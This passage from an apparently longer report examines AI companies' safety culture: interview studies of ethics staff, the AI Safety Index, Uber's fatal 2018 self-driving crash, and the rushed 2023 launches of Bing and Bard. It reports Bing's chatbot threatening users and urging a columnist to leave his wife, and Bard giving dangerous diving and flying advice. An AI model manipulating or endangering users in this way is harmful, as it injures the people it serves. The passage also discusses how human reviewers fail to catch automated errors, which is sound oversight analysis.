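In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) report similar complaints about hazard analysis, the process of working out in advance how a product could fail and whom it could hurt. One interviewee developed a new method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's timeline. Another interviewee's company knew about specialised software but wouldn't pay for it, so the team tracked hazards in spreadsheets.

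Interviewees also said companies have a reason not to look for hazards, since a company that knows about a danger may be easier to blame for it. One company rewarded looking by paying a bonus to employees who had reported a potential failure that later occurred. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed only eight of the 37 people they approached, so their study shows that these things happen but not how often.

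### Influence without authority

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, examined how ethics staff make changes when they have little formal power. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms. Participants rarely described open hostility. Sam (all names are pseudonyms) found product teams receptive, but the teams told her they had to get to launch. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would support delaying someone else's launch over an ethical issue.

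Product managers had most of the power because they controlled the people, money and time. If an ethics worker wanted a dataset relabelled, the product team might have to pay for it from its project budget. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when major changes were expensive and likely to delay the launch. Participants had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, but they usually couldn't insist on it.

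Practitioners relied on persuasion. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, identified a team's most influential members and made sure they attended when he presented his results. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. These tactics sometimes worked, but they depended on personal relationships. Companies kept breaking those up by reorganising, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

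Objecting could also be risky. An ethics worker might have to tell colleagues to cancel a product when those colleagues earned promotions by meeting launch dates and improving product metrics. Dave, who had started the ethics work at one company, left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower without protection.

Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about this work. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own company. The sample is tiny but useful, because the answers don't depend on how ethics workers see their own influence.

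For an earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their jobs, and 14 worked on their projects alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews.

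Both studies also found companies that did better. A few of Ali and colleagues' participants described compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project and a committee that had to approve sensitive uses. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies where managers held teams to their commitments and an internal board reviewed the issues. At a workshop Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups wanted to go further and give a veto that commercial considerations could not override to people at many levels, from individual employees to board members.

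### Proving value in clicks and revenue

The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed most commonly said that their employers judged them on work that generated revenue. Those in product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). These measures can make useful safety work look like a failure. If a team stops a model from recommending harmful videos, people may click less, and the company's figures will show the lost clicks but not the harm avoided.

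Many companies choose a "North Star" metric, a main measure that every team should help to improve. James, one of Ali and colleagues' participants, was an intern at a company whose North Star metrics concerned engagement (how much people used its products). His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing the spread of content. He saw no evidence strong enough while he was there, and without it the company kept prioritising engagement. Before the Challenger launch, NASA similarly expected its contractor's engineers to prove that flying was unsafe.

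Some practitioners make their case in these terms, arguing that fixing a problem before launch costs less than fixing it afterwards. Others try to create an ethics metric. Dave had been advised that getting the chief executive to adopt one as a North Star metric would change everything.

A new metric can also cause problems. When one ethics worker recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80 or 85 per cent, and he often had no clear answer. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. A pass mark would probably have rewarded them for doing so.

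Product teams also worried that fairness work would make their models less accurate. Dave often heard this objection but said his suggestions had not made models worse in practice.

### What has improved

Deng and colleagues found changes over the six years. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some discovered bias in their models by accident. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established procedures for testing fairness, and companies have created more specialised jobs and oversight committees. Good documentation now counts towards some staff's performance targets.

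Most of these studies compare different groups of people, so some of the change may come from whom the researchers recruited. Vaast made a stronger comparison by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. These practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But in studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners still reported large staffing gaps between responsible AI work and core development.

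Regulation is one of practitioners' best arguments for more resources. It gives managers a reason to act that doesn't depend on a persuasive colleague, and even an expected law can lead companies to create roles and policies. Customer demand can have a similar effect. In two studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers asked for it.

Deng and colleagues warn that companies may respond with procedures that change little. They compare this to the growth of human resources departments after the United States passed anti-discrimination laws, when courts accepted a firm's procedures as evidence of care even if its treatment of staff had not changed.

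Start-ups have more difficulty than large technology companies, which can at least afford dedicated teams. In a 2021 study, people at small firms recognised the value of checking their models for bias but had little time for it while the business was trying to survive. It is unclear which group the leading AI developers resemble, because they have far more money than a typical start-up but also work very fast. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study. Most existing papers concern older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI, so their findings may not all apply to these developers.

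### What interviews cannot measure

The main weakness of these studies is that they rely on what practitioners say and seldom measure what happened to the products. An ethics worker who loses an argument may have been wrong about the danger, and a team that gets another month for testing may find nothing. Staff in most departments would also like more people and time. Practitioners' complaints can show how a company makes decisions, but not whether a larger safety team would have made its products safer.

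A better test would compare how many faults users encountered in similar products, only some of which had reviewers with the power to delay a launch. Companies rarely give outsiders the access this would require. Deng and colleagues recommend following teams over long periods, which would at least let researchers see whether a warning changed a product.

It is also hard to tell whether interviews make companies look better or worse than they are. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and some may have known about serious problems. But people who are unhappy with an employer may be more willing to talk about it. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented, but this figure also relies on the auditors' own accounts.

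Managers can give a very different account. Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch. His confidence is hard to accept because academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. However, an independent test of his own products would be better evidence than his account or his colleagues' accounts.

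### A comparison based on public documents

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, press reports and academic work rather than interviews. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has formal ethical oversight that has little effect on decisions. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show, because staff may carry out their reviews sincerely. Frimpong concludes that all four companies had visible ethics structures with limited authority, and that competition added pressure by shortening the time for review.

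Frimpong's evidence is thin. Frimpong acknowledges that public sources do not reveal internal decisions and that one researcher did all the coding. A bigger problem is that Frimpong chose firms that faced strong competition and already had documented disputes, so the study cannot show whether firms under less pressure have fewer disputes. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treats the case as a sign that mature oversight can weaken under pressure, so it is hard to see what would count against the theory. Some of the sourcing is also weak. For example, the discussion of Meta's generative AI relies partly on a work from 2018, years before Meta released its Llama models. The study is most useful for the questions it raises, such as whether a reviewer can delay a launch.

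### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers the leading developers. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded each area. The scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

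| Company | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

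The Index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group on launches, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. It reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The four highest-ranked companies had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development on their own if their models came close to agreed danger limits.

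The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places in the Index. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but openness also raises a company's score directly. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company took part in the survey. A company that did good safety work in private would therefore score badly.

The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute publishes only their average grades, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The Index is best at showing what companies disclose and promise, but like the interviews, it lacks evidence about effects on products.

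### Counting safety staff

A simpler measure would be the share of a company's employees who work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports a count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI accounted for about 200 of them and xAI for two or three, so the average describes neither company well. Mentat also notes that the count has no clear definition of safety work.

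How a company defines safety staff can greatly change the share it reports. For example, a company with 1,000 employees might have 30 people who work full-time on safety and 80 engineers who spend half their time on it, equivalent to another 40 full-time staff. It could report that 3 per cent of its workforce is on safety if it counts only the full-time staff, or 7 per cent if it includes the engineers' time. A company that gives every product team some safety duties may look worse on the full-time count than one that puts all the work in a separate department, even if it does more safety work.

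The safety share also depends on the size of the rest of the company. If the same company hired 500 salespeople, its full-time safety share would fall from 3 to 2 per cent without anyone leaving the safety team. AI developers are in fact hiring heavily in sales. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17 to 31 per cent of open roles at Anthropic, and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Comparing safety staff with other researchers would avoid this problem, but companies would still have to agree on who belongs in each group.

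Published research is another possible measure, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) aims to compare companies by their number of publications. But a company has a commercial reason to keep its best methods for building stronger models secret, and less reason to hide safety research. Safety can therefore make up a much larger share of its publications than of its work.

Shares of compute would be at least as hard to compare. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but it also helps prepare the product for sale, so one company might count it as safety and another might not. And if a company doubles the compute it gives safety researchers but triples its total, their share drops by a third even though they have more compute.

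## Uber's self-driving unit before the fatal crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Interview studies seldom show whether a lost argument about safety led to an injury, but the official inquiry into this crash did connect a death to an AI team's organisation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It decided that the probable cause was the car's human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone instead of watching the road. It also found that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its operators poorly and had done too little to keep them alert, and it attributed all of this to an inadequate safety culture.

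Uber set up the unit, called the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015. By the time of the crash it employed more than 1,000 people. In Tempe it had 40 cars and 254 operators, who sat behind the wheel and were supposed to take over when the software made a mistake.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at 44 mph. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Hard braking could have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds, but the software did not recognise that she was crossing.

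| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Travelling along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
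| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so it recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object. As a result, it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to consider that a pedestrian might be trying to cross away from a crosswalk.

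When avoiding a collision needed harder braking than Uber allowed, the software waited one second. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator. If a collision was still unavoidable after that, the software slowed the car gently instead of braking as hard as it was allowed to. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause needless violent manoeuvres.

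Removing the delay alone would probably have reduced the impact speed only modestly, because Uber also limited how quickly the car could increase its braking, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### How Uber came to rely on one person

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research,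 a British research centre, also tested the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

Uber's technical reasons were real, but engineers could solve the problem. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, they had moved Uber's radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and both systems then ran together.

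Because Volvo's braking system was off and Uber's own braking was restricted, Uber depended on the operator in an emergency. Each car had carried two employees, one at the wheel and one in the passenger seat who noted the car's mistakes on a laptop, until Uber combined the jobs in September and October 2017. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free* reports a further defence from an Uber spokesperson, who said the second employee had been there to collect feedback on the car's performance, not for safety.

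The NTSB concluded that removing the second person, whatever their official role, took away a safeguard. That person could notice hazards and would remind the driver of her task. The remaining operator had more to do, including using the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. A software engineer quoted in Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* compared this to looking at a phone for 10 to 15 per cent of the drive.

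Nobody can know whether a second employee would have seen Herzberg in time, since they might have been looking at a laptop. But the operator would have found it much harder to stream a television show for the whole trip with a colleague in the next seat. The operator looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding.

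Uber could have discovered this kind of behaviour, because each car had a camera pointing at the operator. Managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Finding that many through occasional checks should have suggested that other operators were breaking the rule undetected. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

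The unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan saying who was responsible for assessing risks. The head of operations had the safety manager's duties on top of his own job, but no experience in safety management. Uber removed each safeguard for a separate reason: false alarms, radar interference and a better tablet. Each decision looked more acceptable if the operator was reliable, so the unit needed someone to notice that Uber was also making the operator less reliable. This closely fits Rasmussen's account of layered defences, in which people cannot see which layers others have removed.

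The unit also failed to apply what its staff knew about pedestrians to its software. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Yet the software had no provision for pedestrians who intended to cross away from crosswalks.

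### Miles, interventions and a ride for the chief executive

The NTSB established what Uber had removed, but its report does not examine whether executives were pushing the unit to go faster. Journalists covered that question, relying on internal documents and on current and former staff.

Uber measured progress partly by how far a car drove before a human had to take over. Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* that in March 2018 Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. The article drew on 100 pages of company documents and two anonymous sources. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California.

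The two figures are not directly comparable. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* explains that rivals' numbers came from reports to Californian regulators, while Uber's came from internal documents because Arizona required no reports. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as an intervention. According to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, Uber's operators took over about every 0.7 miles on one Arizona route in March 2017 and every 1.3 miles on another. Fortune (2017) gives about 200 miles between takeovers for the same period, counting only those made to prevent a serious accident. Waymo left thousands of routine takeovers out of its 2016 report. Uber's trouble meeting its own target is therefore better evidence of a struggling programme than the gap with Waymo.

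Miles per intervention is vulnerable to Goodhart's law because operators can raise the figure by intervening less. Suppose a fleet drives 1,300 miles and its operators intervene 100 times, or once every 13 miles. If they let 20 of those situations play out because they were doubtful cases, the figure rises to 16.25 miles although the software has not improved. The NTSB describes a similar criticism of California's reporting rule, that a developer can improve its count by making the software keep control for longer, closer to the limit of what is safe. No published evidence shows that Uber's operators or engineers used either method to reach 13 miles.

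The unit also counted total distance. Matousek, citing the New York Times, reports that Uber's test miles rose from one million in September 2017 to over three million by the time of the crash. Staff told Business Insider that moving to one operator per car doubled the distance two employees could cover. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed more test cars, which supports this part of the press account but does not show that anyone pursued mileage for its own sake.

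Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, had considered closing the self-driving unit when he arrived. He was due to ride in one of its cars in April 2018. Boing Boing (2018) quotes the New York Times as reporting that the Arizona team wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. According to Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, employees and documents they saw indicated that the unit had turned off emergency braking partly to impress him.

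The inquiry confirmed the restricted braking but not this motive. Both explanations could be true, because the same adjustment reduces false alarms and makes a demonstration more comfortable. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, on 4brad, the self-driving commentator Brad Templeton explains that a car cannot brake for everything, and that engineers can always make the ride smoother by having it brake for fewer things. A documented order linking the braking settings to the April visit would confirm the motive, but the NTSB report mentions neither such an order nor the visit.

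The evidence for a launch date is more direct, because Khosrowshahi discussed it publicly. TechRadar's *Uber wants its self-driving cars picking up passengers in 18 months* (2018) reports that he said in January 2018 that the public might be using the cars in as few as 18 months. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, cites New York Times reporting on an earlier internal plan to start a service in Arizona by December. Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver* (2018) reports a January interview in which the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, said Uber would not remove human operators until the cars had proved safe. He added, "We're going aggressively too". Waymo was already testing cars without anyone at the wheel.

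### A warning five days before

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations who was about to leave for another job, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including Meyhofer and the vice-president for software. The Information, a technology news site, later published the email, and Fortune (2018) says it checked the claims with current and former employees. Miller wrote that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that several operators did not seem properly vetted or trained. He asked Uber to put two people back in each car. The Verge Today (2018) reports that he also thought the company could cut its fleet by 85 per cent, which suggests he saw little value in the extra miles.

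Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the official ones. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that the cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles". At that rate, the two million miles Uber added between September 2017 and the crash would have produced over 130 collisions. Uber's records, as the NTSB describes them, contain only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have counted minor damage and accidents that happened while a human was driving, since he usually blamed the operators. Uber's records may also have been incomplete.

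The email still shows that a manager told senior people about weak operators and the lack of a second operator five days before the crash. The inquiry later criticised the removal of the second operator too. The email doesn't show that Uber ignored him, because five days is little time to reorganise a fleet. Uber replied that its later safety review had covered his concerns. Matousek reports that some employees had objected earlier, when Uber removed the second operator, telling managers that one person might not stay alert for long periods.

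Meyhofer disputed the accounts of his unit at a staff meeting in November 2018, saying that journalists had taken former employees' words out of context. Khosrowshahi also called the coverage sensational, but in the transcript published in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* he admitted that Uber had screwed up. His admission is stronger evidence than Meyhofer's denial, though he did not say which decisions he meant.

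Uber dropped the second operator because everything had been going so well that it decided it no longer needed a dedicated observer, according to a statement by the NTSB's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attached to the agency's report. That would resemble the normalisation of deviance, with uneventful drives making fewer safeguards seem normal. But if the cars could barely manage 13 miles without help, as the press reported, things were not going well, and a more convincing explanation is that Uber was trying to accumulate miles before a launch. The NTSB did not trace the staffing decision back to budgets and deadlines, as the Columbia investigators had done at NASA, so its findings don't settle which explanation is right.

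### What changed, and who answered for it

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and commissioned an outside review. When it resumed in December 2018, it tested on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed much faster braking, and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

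Uber also created a safety department separate from development and testing, hired people with long experience in safety management to run it, and let any employee request a halt to testing. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might have the most lasting benefit, but said only that the plan for a safety management system, together with closer supervision of operators, "begins to address" the deficiencies. Uber expected to need until 2024 to put the whole system in place. Some employees told Business Insider that the internal problems behind the earlier practices remained.

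Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The criminal case therefore addressed the immediate cause the NTSB had identified, but not the organisational causes.

Uber did not complete its safety plan while it owned the self-driving unit. In September 2020, The Information reported, in an article quoted on Slashdot, that many people at Uber expected the unit to lose the race to its rivals. That December, Uber agreed to transfer the unit to the self-driving company Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By April 2025, Uber was offering rides in Waymo's self-driving cars, according to *Uber CEO* (Jones, 2025).

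### Lessons for language models

The finding about human attention carries over best to AI development, because it concerns people more than cars. The NTSB cites research on pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators showing that people are poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, and worse when failures are rare. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands from a coding model, and must still check each new one, has a task similar to Vasquez's. People may therefore supervise a better model less carefully. An AI developer that counts human approval as a safeguard needs to test whether reviewers notice planted errors, just as Uber needed to watch its recordings of operators.

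The braking trade-off also has a close counterpart in language models. A model that refuses too many harmless requests annoys users, much as a car that brakes for drifting leaves annoys passengers. Making the model refuse less often can be sensible, but some harmful requests will get through unless the model also gets better at distinguishing them from harmless ones. Whether this is dangerous depends on the other defences. If another team is weakening its filters or cutting its reviewers in the same month, someone has to be responsible for reviewing all the changes together.

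The number of reviewers alone is a poor guide to safety. Uber had one person in each car and Waymo was testing some cars with none, so it is more useful to compare how often the software fails and what catches the failures. The Tempe case cannot show what ratio of staff to models is safe, or how much each missing defence increased the risk.

A similar connection would usually be harder to prove for a language model. Uber's car recorded its speed and classifications to within a fraction of a second, the harm was immediate, and a federal agency had the authority to investigate. If someone acts on a model's bad advice weeks later, investigators may not be able to tell how much the advice mattered. A faulty model can also give the same advice to many people before anyone notices. But a developer can test a model on millions of dangerous requests before release without exposing anyone to the answers,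 so it has less excuse than Uber had for discovering a basic flaw in public.

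## Microsoft and Google in 2023, xAI in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within four months, Google and Microsoft (which had invested in OpenAI and used its models) both launched chatbots despite written warnings from their staff. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to catch up with the leading developers. Nobody investigated the Microsoft and Google launches the way the NTSB investigated Uber's crash, so most of what outsiders know comes from recordings, leaked messages and staff who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously.

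### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and a team called Ethics and Society helped product teams apply them. The team peaked in 2020 at about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A former employee quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* said product staff would read the principles and not know how they applied to their work.

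In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team to other groups, leaving about seven people. Platformer obtained audio of a meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, explained the decision. He said the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he answered, "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will". He also said the team was not going away, and that more of its work would happen inside product teams.

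On 6 March 2023 the remaining staff learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team, during a round of 10,000 job cuts across the company. Three months earlier, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Montgomery had emailed them that their work remained vital.

The recording is unusually good evidence because a named manager gives the reason for a cut in his own words. A manager delivering bad news may prefer to blame his superiors, but Microsoft's reply to Platformer did not dispute what he said. The recording explains only the October reorganisation. There is no similar record of the reason for the March closure, which came with company-wide layoffs.

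Microsoft answered that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, told The New York Times that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. This may well be true, but neither reply gives the number of people who did this work full-time. Moving ethics staff into product teams can help, since the practitioners Ali and colleagues interviewed had more success when they joined a project at the design stage. But staff inside a product team usually report to the manager who wants to launch the product.

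In 2022 the team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, a tool built on OpenAI's image model, could closely copy a living artist's style if a user typed the artist's name and a medium such as painting. The team proposed blocking living artists' names and creating a marketplace where artists could sell their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in its test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be accurate, in which case the team had some influence over the product but could not insist on its own remedies.

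### Bing's first weeks

Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Nadella told The Verge that day that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

In the spring of 2022, ethicists and other employees had warned in writing that a chatbot like this could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. Five current and former employees told The New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its responsible AI guidelines. Three people involved said that ethics specialists working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had trained its models on. Crampton replied that key people did have access to the training data.

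Most notoriously, the chatbot sometimes became hostile or emotional in long conversations. It threatened some users and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the announcement, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, explaining that very long chats could confuse the model.

None of the staff warnings that The New York Times describes covered this behaviour. After the launch, the remaining ethics staff recorded worries that people would depend on the chatbot too much, believe its mistakes, or take it for a human because it used "I" and emojis. Keeping all 30 people might not have prevented the failure. Longer testing would have been more likely to prevent it if testers had held long conversations. The five-question limit would have been just as easy to impose on the first day.

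Not all of Microsoft's executives concluded that the company had moved too fast. In March, a month after the Bing launch, the technology executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. A company that believes this is in much the same position as the teams in the winner-takes-all race models, where a tiny lead can decide the winner. The email could not have influenced the launch, and it is one executive's opinion rather than company policy.

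### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had been more cautious than Microsoft. In 2020 it announced a chatbot called Meena but decided that releasing it was too risky, three people told The New York Times. This caution also made work harder for Google's own engineers. A former employee told Bloomberg (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023) that before ChatGPT, engineers could find it hard to get access to the company's most advanced models, so they often tried out ideas on other companies' models instead.

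In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red". The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how the company's whole agenda changed in nine days, after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare AI products immediately. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed product safety. Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended their meeting and described it to her staff in a recording the newspaper reviewed. She said Walker told the executives that this was the company's priority, asked for their concerns, and added, "Let's get in line". Some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

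Google also set up a fast-track review called the Green Lane and said in an internal presentation that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. It scored its products' readiness in several categories. Gennai told her group that child safety still required 100 per cent but that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might need only 80 or 85 per cent instead of 99. If the score is the share of checks that a product passes, Google was prepared to accept 15 to 20 failures in 100 instead of one. Google lowered this standard after a competitor's launch, and Barkett and colleagues propose such timing as a sign that deviance is becoming normal, although a company can reasonably decide that some faults matter less than others.

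The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported a similar reaction at Meta, the owner of Facebook, where employees were circulating memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI.

### The Bard risk review

Before launching its chatbot, Bard, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February 2023 an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

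In March two reviewers in Gennai's group assessed Bard's risks and recommended blocking the launch. Bloomberg reported that Gennai overruled them. Two people told The New York Times that she edited the reviewers' document, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

Gennai disputed this account. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the reviewers' list, then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead with a limited launch and extra safeguards. She also said that, because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to launch it. Google has not published the original and edited documents, so outsiders cannot check whether she made the risks look milder. But her account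 confirms that the reviewers had no say over the launch. If she did remove the recommendation, the leaders who made the decision may not have known that two specialists wanted to stop it.

Bard's testers were right that it made things up, as every chatbot did at the time. Whether that made the launch irresponsible depends on how many people would act on its advice. Neither Bloomberg nor The New York Times links an injury to Bard, and some staff told Bloomberg they considered it safer than competing chatbots. Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debate.

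Google's safety staff also described a loss of influence. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and reported that people responsible for the ethics of new products had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools. Google had promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics team, but in January 2023 its responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance, in a round of 12,000 job cuts. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in these teams. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, with some exceptions such as research papers, cloud products and sensitive subjects.

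### From Bard to Gemini 2.5 Pro

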